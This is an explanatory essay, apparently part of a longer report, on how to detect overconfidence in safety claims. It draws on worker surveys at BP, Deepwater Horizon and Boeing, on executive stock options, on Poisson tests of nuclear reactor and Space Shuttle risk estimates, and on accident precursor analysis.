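On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, BP paid for an independent review of its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is usually called the Baker Panel, after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker.

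The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of explosions and fires, which gave it "a false sense of confidence". BP had practical reasons to track injuries. Regulators required companies to report them, oil companies compared their rates with one another, and the safety targets in BP's refinery pay schemes were mainly about personal safety. Driving accounted for 70% of the deaths among BP's employees and contractors in 2003, so a campaign for safer driving made sense, but executives could learn little from it about the condition of a refinery's relief valves.

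BP also had contrary evidence. It recognized in 2003 that it was making less progress on leaks than on injuries, and it tracked some measures of process safety at its refineries. The panel thought the company had not understood or accepted what those measures implied about the risk of a major accident.

In May 2006, the panel surveyed the five refineries' workers about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 employees and contractors (72%) took part. One of its 65 statements was that refinery management gave process safety a high priority "through actions and not just empty slogans". The percentages who disagreed were:

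| Refinery | Operators | Operations managers | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toledo | 54 | 12 | 42 |
| Texas City | 29 | 6 | 23 |
| Carson | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Whiting | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Cherry Point | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The managers were partly rating themselves, which probably widened the gaps. At Cherry Point, 13% of operators and 17% of operations managers agreed that process safety came second to production "in my work group", so the gap was reversed. At Toledo, the gap on this statement was still 30 points.

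Higher-ranking staff didn't always have a more favourable view of safety. At Whiting, 44% of full-time health, safety, security and environment staff thought process safety programmes had inadequate funding, compared with 26% of operators, 12% of maintenance managers and 5% of contractors. The specialists may have known more about what the programmes needed, but they also had an interest in larger budgets, and a survey can't show how much each influenced their answers.

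The panel's technical consultants provided a third measurement by reviewing the refineries' process safety directly. Their work and the panel's own showed that BP's system did not ensure timely equipment inspections or timely compliance with its rules on critical alarms and emergency shutdown devices. The panel found material deficiencies at all five refineries, along with tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. These findings support the view of the worried operators at Toledo and Texas City over that of their managers. They also suggest that many operators at the other refineries were too positive about safety.

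Cherry Point is the most useful case for studying overconfidence. Its staff gave the most positive answers in the survey. Among employees in jobs close to process hazards, 95% agreed that the refinery encouraged people to raise concerns, compared with 67% at Toledo. The panel agreed that Cherry Point's safety culture was very strong, but thought it had "an overconfidence that may reduce its sense of vulnerability". Staff believed they knew what was best for their refinery and sometimes resisted oversight from headquarters, including programmes meant to find process hazards.

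A comparison of managers with operators would have missed this, because the two groups largely agreed. But the panel's judgment is open to question. It criticized BP's headquarters for overloading refineries with initiatives and for weak leadership on process safety, so Cherry Point's staff had some grounds for distrusting instructions from above. To show that the staff were overconfident, the panel would have needed to compare their estimate of the refinery's risk with an independent one.

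Evidence of what people at Texas City believed before the explosion has to come from earlier documents, because the survey took place 14 months after it. In January 2005, a study by the Telos Consulting Group reported concern about the condition of the refinery's equipment, inadequate training and unclear responsibility for safety. The site's safety plan for 2005 listed among its key risks that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". This shows that some people at the site did not think the refinery was safe, although the prediction wasn't specific to an explosion, since a fall or a vehicle accident would also have fulfilled it.

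According to the Baker Panel, BP's senior executives apparently believed they were managing process risks properly. If so, they were overconfident, but it would be misleading to say the same of Texas City, where managers had commissioned studies of the problem and tried to fix it, without much success. The people who set a company's budget can be overconfident even when the company has the information it needs. The Chemical Safety Board blamed deficiencies at all levels of the corporation.

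The panel had no results from other companies to compare with BP's, so it couldn't say whether BP was worse than the rest of the industry. It published its questionnaire, which could have made that comparison possible if other firms had used it. *The impact of the BP baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list two years later. Respondents thought the panel's findings applied to other plants, but said few organizations had given their own staff the questionnaire.

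### Surveys taken before the trouble

A survey completed before an accident is better evidence of what staff believed than one completed afterwards, because the accident can't have influenced their answers. In *Safety Culture Assessment: A Mission Impossible?*, Stian Antonsen (2009) used such a survey from Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil platform. Staff described safety there in largely favourable terms. About a year later, in November 2004, gas blew out of a well and rose from the seabed around the platform, but it did not ignite and nobody died.

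Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority found serious failures in how the operator had planned and carried out the work on the well, including poor risk assessment and too little involvement by managers. Antonsen compared the survey with the later investigations and found that their descriptions had little in common.

The staff may have been overconfident, but there are other explanations. A general questionnaire may not cover the planning of a particular well, and many people on a platform know little about that planning. The investigators also knew that something had gone wrong and went looking for faults. Antonsen's study does show that a favourable survey can miss serious weaknesses, but it can't show how often favourable surveys come before trouble, because he chose a platform that had nearly had a disaster.

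The drilling contractor Transocean received a more mixed warning. At its request, Lloyd's Register, a company that assesses industrial safety, surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon rig between 12 and 16 March 2010. On 20 April, the well blew out and the explosion killed 11 people. According to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the disaster, the reviewers had called the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management, but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

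That question asks about colleagues, so a frightened person can answer it without admitting fear. The reviewers also looked for dangers the crews might be unaware of. They warned that Transocean's frontline workers probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. If so, the staff themselves were overconfident, and noticing this would have required people with independent knowledge of the hazards, since comparing staff and executive ratings would not have revealed it.

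The survey didn't predict the blowout, which also depended on decisions by BP, the well's majority owner, and by other contractors. Without results from many accident-free rigs for comparison, it's also unclear how alarming the 46% figure is.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to convene a panel of outside experts to review the company's safety culture. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organization on safety culture. Employees also doubted that Boeing's systems for reporting concerns would protect them from retaliation.

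On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and federal investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. One aircraft is weak evidence about a whole company, but the FAA soon audited Boeing and found multiple cases in which it had allegedly broken manufacturing quality rules. These findings make the worried employees' view more credible, but they don't measure how far Boeing's executives overrated the safety of its aircraft, because none of these reviews compared an executive's estimate of the risk with an independent one.

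### Adding observation and interviews

An assessment can look for contradictions between what managers say and what people do, rather than rely on disagreement between two groups. Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues (2017), in *Digging deeper! Insights from a multi-method assessment of safety culture*, developed such an assessment for German nuclear plants. They used the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein's distinction between visible practices, stated values and unspoken assumptions. For example, if managers insist on following the rules but tolerate breaches, staff may assume that experienced people can decide which rules matter.

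The researchers compiled a list of 64 work practices, such as reporting safety deficiencies and meeting maintenance deadlines. They drew the list from a literature search, 12 interviews and a team member's month of observation at the plant. They then asked 24 middle managers to rate, from 1 to 7, how fully the plant applied each practice, and how confident they were in each rating. They compared the practices with stated values and used the inconsistencies to look for underlying assumptions. They repeated the assessment at a second plant and judged that the method had adequate validity.

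The confidence ratings could help detect overprecision, or excessive certainty. An observer could check a sample of the practices to see whether managers who were very sure of their ratings were right more often than those who were unsure. Without such a check, the method relies heavily on middle managers for its picture of daily practice, and they, like executives, may be mistaken about what happens on a night shift.

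Assessors also have to interpret what they see, and another team might interpret it differently. A good test would be to send two teams to the same plant without letting them compare notes. If they identified different assumptions, the plant's managers would have little reason to act on either report.

The main resource an assessment needs is skilled labour. The IAEA advises that assessors need a grounding in fields such as psychology and sociology, which technical organizations often lack, and that organizations should get outside help with their first assessment. It also warns that assessments aimed at finding faults tend to make people defensive. This makes overconfidence harder to measure, because assessors have to look for errors while depending on the cooperation of the people who may have made them.

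The Baker Panel's review took about a year. Besides the survey, the panel and its staff visited all five refineries, interviewed workers, managers and executives, and reviewed more than 340,000 pages of documents. Few companies will pay for such a thorough assessment every year, and most of those that have paid for something similar did so after people had died. A cheaper compromise is to survey everyone and send observers to a few sites, including some with excellent scores, since an assessor who visited only the refineries with the worst answers would have missed Cherry Point.

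### Do executives' stock options reveal overconfidence?

Finance researchers can measure chief executives' overconfidence without asking anyone's opinion, by looking at when they exercise the stock options that companies often give them. These options are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Much of a chief executive's wealth and career already depends on the company, so a cautious one would usually exercise profitable options as soon as the rules allow and spread the money across other investments. One who keeps them is therefore probably very optimistic about the share price.

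Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018), in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*, define the measure as:

confidence = average gain available per unexercised option ÷ share price

If a chief executive can buy shares at $40 and they trade at $100, the available gain is $60 and the confidence measure is 0.6. The average in their sample was 0.28. Under one of their definitions, chief executives are overconfident once they have reached 0.67 at least twice. With this formula, that means keeping options after the share price has risen to about three times the purchase price.

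They compared the measure with industrial accidents at American companies from 1992 to 2015. Firms with overconfident chief executives had about 2.4% fewer accidents. In accident-prone industries the effect was 4.4%, and there was no significant effect elsewhere. They think this is because overconfident executives expect high returns and so invest heavily in equipment and research, and new machinery tends to be safer than old. Consistent with this explanation, the effect appeared in firms short of cash, where other executives would have cut back, but not in firms with plenty of it.

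The 2.4% may understate the effect. The researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents, and the average firm had only 0.22 accidents a year. If 2.4% is the coefficient from that analysis, it corresponds to about 0.03 fewer accidents a year for an average firm, a reduction of roughly 13%.

In *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion. They found higher injury rates at firms with overconfident chief executives, and attributed them to heavier workloads and poor safety culture. Strong unions and good corporate governance reduced the effect. One study counted industrial accidents and the other measured injury rates, so both could be right if overconfident executives buy safer machines but also push their staff harder. Given the conflicting results, it would be rash to predict a plant's safety from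 its chief executive's stock options.

Neither result shows whether these executives were overconfident about safety. Suppose a chief executive correctly believes that the company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would halve its share price. That risk lowers the expected value of the shares by only about 0.5% a year, so an executive who also expects a new product to raise the price by 20% might still keep their stock options. Another executive who wrongly believes the plant can't explode might exercise their options immediately because they expect oil prices to fall.

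The measure also depends on past success, because an option can show a large gain only if the share price has risen a lot. Firms whose shares have tripled may have more money for maintenance, whatever their executives believe. An executive might also keep options for tax reasons, or because they have accurate private information that the business is doing well.

Researchers could test whether keeping stock options is linked to overconfidence about safety by asking chief executives for the yearly probability of a major accident at their sites and having outside engineers estimate the same probability. If executives who kept their options consistently gave lower figures than the engineers, and those who exercised them did not, keeping options would be a useful sign of overconfidence about safety.

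## Predicted accident rates compared with what happened

Engineers usually estimate the yearly probability of a major accident with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In an industry that has had several accidents, researchers can compare the rate PRAs predicted with the actual rate. This tests a safety claim without relying on anyone's opinion of the plant. But major accidents are so rare that the result can depend on which ones researchers count.

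### How a PRA produces an accident rate

A PRA starts with a list of initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power. For each one, analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system or an operator could succeed or fail. They estimate the probability of each failure, often with a fault tree that breaks the system into pumps, valves and switches with known failure records. Multiplying the numbers along one path through the event tree gives the frequency of that accident sequence. For a nuclear plant, adding the frequencies of all the sequences that severely damage the fuel gives the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor per year.

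Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years and has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If both fail, staff have a 9 in 10 chance of restoring power in time. If the generators fail independently, this sequence contributes:

0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 5 in 10 million per year

If 1 in 1,000 of the power cuts comes from a flood that also disables both generators, that adds 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 5 in a million, and makes the total 11 times as high.

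Multiplying the failure rates of separate safety systems understates the risk of an accident when one event can disable several of them. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric made this mistake in 1966, when it multiplied three subsystem failure rates of 1 in 100 and put the yearly chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at one in a million. In 2011, a tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. If each generator had an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing 12 that year would have been about 1 in 100 billion.

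Later probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) include failures with shared causes. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the PRA for Leibstadt, a Swiss nuclear plant, covers more than 200 initiating events and 350 groups of components that could fail together, and runs to more than 10,000 pages.

A subtler dependence can remain between initiating events and the state of the plant's protections. Analysts usually multiply the rate of initiating events by the share of time that the protections are out of action. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, point out that this works only if initiating events are no more frequent at those times than at others. Suppose the protections are down 1% of the time, but initiating events are five times as frequent then, perhaps because maintenance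 work both disables equipment and causes faults. The protections would be down for nearly 5% of initiating events, so the PRA would understate the risk by a factor of almost five. Wortman and colleagues call this bias optimistic, but the PRA could instead overstate the risk if operators postpone risky work while the protections are down.

Omitting a scenario always lowers the total, because a PRA adds up only the sequences analysts have thought of. Lévêque (2013) recounts in *The risk of a major nuclear accident* that safety assessments before 2011 generally assumed a plant would regain power within 24 hours, but Fukushima Daiichi went without it for 11 days. Analysts can also include a scenario but get its frequency wrong. A Japanese research institute had estimated the yearly chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at the site as less than 2 in 100,000. Historical research has identified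 six large earthquakes on that coast since 869, apparently all above magnitude 8, a rate of about 5 in 1,000 per year. Lévêque describes the gap as a factor of 100, but these figures imply at least 250.

Some inputs to risk assessments have been roughly right or too pessimistic. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that the experts behind early probabilistic risk assessments estimated higher rates of initiating events than plant records later showed. It also cites a comparison of predicted and recorded reliability for five types of safety system. The predictions were reasonably consistent with the records for four types, and there was too little data to judge the fifth.

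Checking that a risk model includes every way an accident could happen is much harder than checking the reliability of a pump. Wheatley and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's models missed 30% of the significant accident precursors (events that could have led to core damage) at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

### The Poisson test and the rule of three

If accidents happen independently and at a constant average rate, the chance of exactly k accidents is:

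P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Here m is the expected number of accidents, the yearly rate times the years of operation. To test a claimed rate, a researcher calculates m, then adds up the probabilities of the observed number of accidents and every larger number. If the sum is tiny, either the claim is wrong or something very unlikely happened.

The same formula gives a range of plausible rates. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, calculate this range for four accidents. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from 1.09 to 10.24, because an expected number of 1.09 would produce four or more accidents only 2.5% of the time, and one of 10.24 would produce four or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is more than nine times the lower.

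If no accidents occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the risk per trial is p, the chance of no accidents in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Organizations often claim more than their accident records support. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 called it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years of commercial operation had passed without a fuel-melting accident. That record shows only that the rate was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor-year, while the study's own estimate was 1 in 20,000. Confirming that estimate would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without such an accident.

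In 2011, India's prime minister said the country's nuclear plants had an "impeccable" safety record over 335 reactor-years. That record puts an upper bound of 1 in 112 per reactor-year on the accident rate. Raju makes the same point with a slightly longer record. Even if Indian reactors averaged one core-damage accident every 1,000 reactor-years, they would have had a 67% chance of running for 394 reactor-years without one.

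### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and, by Raju's count, had eight core-damage accidents, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. Three were the reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi, and two were at Saint-Laurent in France. The others were at Three Mile Island in the United States, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and Greifswald in East Germany.

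The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. If that had been the true rate worldwide, 15,000 reactor-years would have produced 1.5 accidents on average, and the chance of eight or more would have been about 0.00017. Eight occurred, which is about five times the goal rate, so anyone who claimed that the world's reactors met the goal would have an overconfidence score of 0.7.

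Raju mainly criticizes the much lower figures that companies quoted when selling reactors to India. The French company Areva claimed about 7 in 10 million for its EPR reactor. Westinghouse claimed 5 in 10 million for its AP1000, and the Indian operator claimed 1 in 10 million for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam.

He asks how probable it is that the true rate is as low as claimed, given the accidents so far. Answering this requires a prior, a set of probabilities assigned to the possible rates before looking at the record. Raju gives equal weight to equal ranges of rates. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the probability that the true rate is no higher than a very small claimed rate r is then approximately:

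(r × T)^(n + 1) ÷ (n + 1)!

For the Kudankulam figure, the probability is about 1 in 10^31. Counting Fukushima as one accident raises it to about 4 in 10^24. Raju warns against taking the exact values seriously, but argues that any reasonable assumptions would give a negligible probability.

His choice of prior favours his conclusion, but it isn't the main weakness of the argument. Before any evidence, his prior makes a rate between 1 and 2 in 1,000 about 10,000 times as probable as a rate below 1 in 10 million. A prior that gives equal weight to each factor of ten raises the Kudankulam result to about 7 in 10^28, which is still negligible. For a claimed rate of 1 in 10,000, the probabilities are about 0.00003 with his prior and 0.0002 with the alternative.

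The larger problem is that no EPR or AP1000 had operated by 2012. The accidents happened at other, mostly much older designs, so they count against the new ones only if safety hasn't improved too much. Raju allows for improvement by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gains experience, and still finds a probability of about 3 in 10^16 that the EPR figure is right. But he caps the total improvement at a factor of 50. Areva's claim requires the EPR to be about 740 times as safe as the historical average, so his assumption nearly rules the claim out in advance. His calculation can refute a claim of this level of safety for past reactors, but not for a new design.

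### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues wrote their report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly to answer calculations like these, which had become more common after Fukushima. They argue that using a worldwide accident rate means assuming that all reactors have the same design and operating conditions and that none has changed over time.

American probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) suggest that risk varies a great deal between reactors. The report gathers core damage frequency estimates, most of them from 2008 or later, for 61 reactors. The estimates range from about 4 in a million to 100 in a million, with a median of 50 in a million. A plant's risk depends on details such as the number of backup generators, the layout of the equipment and the local danger of floods, so an average that includes Chernobyl is a poor guide to the risk at an inland plant in Illinois.

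Plants have also changed, often because of PRAs. The Reactor Safety Study showed that small pipe breaks could matter more than the large ones designers had planned for, and later PRAs drew attention to the danger of losing all electrical power. The average estimate for American plants has roughly halved since the mid-1990s, partly through real improvements and partly better modelling. If owners fix the causes of each accident, a rate calculated over six decades will exaggerate the present danger.

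The argument is strongest for decisions. A regulator deciding whether a plant needs another generator can run the PRA with and without it and compare the results. Many of the PRA's errors affect both runs and largely cancel out. The worldwide accident rate is the same either way, so the regulator can't use it to make this decision.

All this shows that 1 in 1,900 is the wrong figure for a modern American plant, but not that the PRA figure is right. An industry can say after every accident that it has fixed the cause. If outsiders always accept this, no accident will ever count against the current estimate, so the claim of improvement needs separate evidence.

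Wheatley and colleagues, one of whom worked at the Leibstadt plant, estimated American core damage frequencies from precursor events. They found that the frequencies fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and they think current American probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) values below 1 in 10,000 are credible. If those values are right, Raju's cap of 50 is too low. But they used PRA models to judge how close each event came to an accident, so their estimate misses some of the same risks the models miss.

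Rose and Sweeting found much slower progress with a cruder measure. In one list of known incidents and accidents at power reactors, the yearly rate fell from 0.01 per reactor in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. A second, shorter list from a newspaper showed no clear improvement after the first few years.

Published error ranges don't explain the difference either. Lévêque discusses a PRA for the Surry plant in Virginia with an upper limit of 1.3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 7,700. The observed worldwide rate, which he puts at 1 in 1,300, is about six times that limit. He suggests that the observed rate falls within the range because he mistakenly converts the limit to 1 in 769. Such ranges usually cover only uncertainty about a PRA's inputs, not the possibility that its structure is wrong or its list of scenarios incomplete.

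### Which accidents count?

In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) accept only five of Raju's eight accidents, because they require at least 1% of the core to have melted. At Saint-Laurent, 50 kg of fuel out of more than 100 tonnes melted in 1969, and one fuel channel out of more than 1,000 melted in 1980. They say that some fuel at Greifswald overheated but none melted. This seems a fair reason for excluding all three, because the core damage frequency in a probabilistic risk assessment refers to widespread damage.

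Fukushima is harder to count. Raju counts three accidents because each reactor contributed its own years of operation to the total, while Rose and Sweeting count one because a single tsunami caused all three. All three should count when estimating meltdowns per reactor-year. They should count as one in the Poisson test, because it assumes that accidents are independent and these had a common cause.

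Researchers have also disagreed about the reference class, the set of comparable cases from which they calculate the rate. The table below gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as were counted, under two possible true rates.

| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Chance if true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raju, every reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 160 billion |
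| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 65 million |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 57,000 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| United States only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 27 |

The fifth row is the best for the test because it leaves out the minor melts and counts Fukushima as a single event. That count is compatible with a historical average of 1 in 10,000, but neither it nor any other worldwide count is compatible with 1 in 100,000.

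The American row uses a narrow reference class, which removes most of the differences between reactors but also most of the evidence. From the one American accident, at Three Mile Island, Siu and colleagues estimate a 90% range for the core damage frequency of about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The median PRA figure of 1 in 20,000 is well within that range, but so is a frequency ten times higher.

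Counting a narrower class of reactors doesn't always make the industry look safer. Siu and colleagues cite an estimate based only on boiling-water reactors with containment buildings like those at Fukushima. These reactors had three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years, or about one every 630 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues criticize the estimate for treating different designs and sites as identical.

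People can bias the comparison by choosing which class of plants to count after they know where the accidents happened. A defender of nuclear power could exclude Chernobyl because of its Soviet design, Three Mile Island because owners have since improved their control rooms, and Fukushima because few plants face tsunamis. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they remove all three accidents from the record. A fair test would fix the class before looking at the record, or at least report results for several classes.

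Benjamin and colleagues examine why the Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one major accident per 20,000 reactor-years failed. Three occurred in 15,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. In the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the rate was ten times the prediction. The researchers classify only the third accident, Fukushima, as the result of a known type of risk. The study had not accounted for the poor control-room instruments that made Three Mile Island worse, and risk analyses at the time did not cover mistakes like those the operators made at Chernobyl. If this classification is right, the study was roughly accurate about the dangers it covered, and the additional accidents came from dangers it left out. But the argument rests on three accidents, which the researchers classified afterwards.

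### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, as NASA's managers claimed, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. If it had been about 1 in 100, as working engineers told Feynman, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%.

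The managers' figure is therefore untenable, and choosing a different reference class would not change this, because the test uses only the Shuttle's own flights. The engineers' figure is compatible with two losses in 135 flights, but so is any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

The risk changed over time, and the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's retrospective estimate for the first flight is 1 in 12, so a figure of 1 in 100 would have an overconfidence score of 0.9. At a constant risk of 1 in 12, NASA would lose about two Shuttles in 25 flights on average. It lost one in the first 25, and the chance of losing no more than one was 37%, so the record is consistent with the retrospective estimate. But the record isn't independent confirmation, because the analysts built their model knowing how both Shuttles were lost.

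Hamlin found that the risk then changed in steps rather than falling smoothly. Redesigns after Challenger cut it by about 40%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. To comply with a workplace safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon in the late 1990s to apply foam to the external fuel tank. More debris then struck the Shuttle during launch, and the risk rose by about 80%. Changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Overall, the risk fell by almost a factor of ten in 30 years.

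PRA estimates were better than the managers' but still inconsistent. An early analysis put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, while another put it at 1 in 35. A limited PRA in 1998 gave 1 in 234, a lower risk than in any version of NASA's later full PRA, which gave figures between 1 in 161 and 1 in 90.

NASA could not have known the Shuttle's exact risk at the start, but rockets already had a long record. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said of the real risk that "there was no way to know at the time", in an interview with *Florida Today* that collectSPACE reproduced. But Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The Shuttle used two such rockets on each flight,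 which doubles the risk.

NASA officials rejected this reference class because those rockets carried no crew. They wrote that with a crew aboard, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Carrying a crew is a good reason to take more care, but it doesn't show how much safer that care makes the rocket. Feynman also noticed that the officials cited the history of crewed flight in the same passage where they dismissed statistics from past launches.

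The Shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, mostly on test stands, with 13 of the failures in the first half. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise was likely in the next 250,000 seconds. Since an engine runs about 500 seconds per mission, that is a rate of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved. Management's figure for engine failure was 1 in 100,000. Tests of parts can thus show that an extreme claim is implausible before anyone has died.

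Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed much more often on early flights than PRAs predicted. PRAs usually describe a mature rocket, after testing and flying have exposed its worst faults.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated the risk from dangers that engineers had missed or underrated. They compared early and later failure rates and attributed part of the difference to these dangers. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built in a hurry, the total early risk was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas, it was about three times the known risk. For Delta, which engineers developed from an older rocket by replacing its unreliable parts, the total and known risks were about equal. Across the programmes they studied, the total risk typically halved after about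 40 flights.

An engineer can use these factors to correct a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). If the PRA gives a new rocket built under time pressure a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the engineer should expect an early failure rate closer to 1 in 30 or 1 in 10. The correction is rough because separating known from unknown risks takes judgement, but it's probably better than assuming that the PRA has found every risk.

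### The Boeing 787's batteries

When Boeing sought certification for its 787 airliner, it estimated that the lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once every 10 million flight hours. Raju reports that this happened twice in the first 52,000 flight hours, and that the whole fleet was grounded as a result.

Boeing's figure implied 0.0052 events in that time and about a 1 in 74,000 chance of two or more. The observed rate was one event per 26,000 hours, about 385 times the prediction, which gives an overconfidence score of 2.6. With only two events, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 1.7 to 3.1, and even the lower end means Boeing's figure was too low by a factor of nearly 50.

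Selection alone is unlikely to explain why this prediction looks so bad. People noticed it because it failed, and an airliner has many parts with predicted failure rates. But if Boeing had made 1,000 such predictions and all were accurate, the chance that at least one would look this bad would be only about 1.3%. The failures are strong evidence that Boeing misjudged these batteries, but they don't show how often it misjudged other components.

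### From a model to a firm

When a PRA fails the Poisson test, the result doesn't show whether analysts omitted a scenario, ignored a shared cause or used a bad failure rate. Passing is weak evidence that the PRA is right. At the median American estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 100 reactors would have one core-damage accident every 200 years on average. If the true rate were five times as high, the average would be one every 40 years, but there would still be a 37% chance of no accidents in the next 40 years. The fleet would have to run for 600 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 20,000.

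Comparing predicted and actual accident rates across an industry shows the average error, but a few dangerous firms can account for most of it. Suppose the claimed accident risk at each of 100 plants is 1 in 10,000, and the claim is correct for 95 of them. If the risk at the other five is 1 in 100, the average risk is about 6 in 10,000 and the industry's overconfidence score is 0.8. But the 95 plants each have a score of 0 and the other five each have a score of 2, so the industry's score is wrong for every plant.

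A single firm almost never has enough accidents to test a moderate claim about its accident rate. An operator with 20 reactors would need 1,500 accident-free years to show that its core damage frequency was below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Even if a firm's record refuted its claim, that wouldn't show the firm had believed the claim.

Raju suspects that reactor suppliers don't believe their own figures, because they resisted an Indian law that could make them repay up to 25 billion rupees of compensation after an accident caused by faulty equipment. At a risk of 1 in 10 million, insurance against this should cost about 2,500 rupees per reactor per year. He suggests that suppliers might fear a government would ignore the legal limit, but even a loss of $200 billion, a high estimate for Fukushima, would cost only $20,000 a year to insure. Their resistance is evidence of private doubt, and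 therefore of dishonesty rather than overconfidence. The evidence is not conclusive, since a firm may refuse to risk even a very unlikely loss that would bankrupt it, or may worry about the precedent for contracts elsewhere.

The best available estimate for one firm combines its own record with everyone else's. Raju gives a method for countries that works equally well for companies. Let κ be the firm's risk relative to the rest of the industry, so that 0.5 means half as dangerous. The most likely accident rate for the firm is then:

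(firm's accidents + others' accidents) ÷ (firm's years + others' years ÷ κ)

Suppose a firm has run reactors for 400 reactor-years without an accident, while the rest of the world has had five accidents in 14,600. If κ is 0.5, the firm's estimated rate is 5 ÷ (400 + 29,200), or about one accident per 5,900 reactor-years. Leaving out the firm's own record would change this only to about one per 5,800, but lowering κ to 0.1 would change it to about one per 29,000. The method works only if the industry has had accidents, so it can't yet test AI developers' ratings of catastrophic risk.

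Nearly everything therefore depends on κ, and a firm that believes it is unusually safe will choose a low value. Raju suggests estimating κ from the rates of less serious incidents, which are frequent enough to compare.

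## Near misses, minor incidents and unreported failures

Firms with too few major accidents to test their safety claims usually have many minor failures. American nuclear plants had one core-damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years. In 2024, the plants sent their regulator 165 reports of shutdowns, broken equipment and similar events, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025).

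Larger counts are more precise. If events happen independently, the typical random error in a count is about its square root, so a count of 4 is uncertain by about 50% and a count of 100 by about 10%. A researcher can therefore tell within a few years whether one plant has twice as many minor failures as another. To draw conclusions about major accidents, the researcher must also assume that minor failures are related to major ones and that the record of minor failures is reasonably complete, and either assumption can be wrong.

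### Turning a partial failure into a probability

Accident precursor analysis calculates how likely a real incident was to end in an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its programme in 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The group that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study had recommended something similar the year before.

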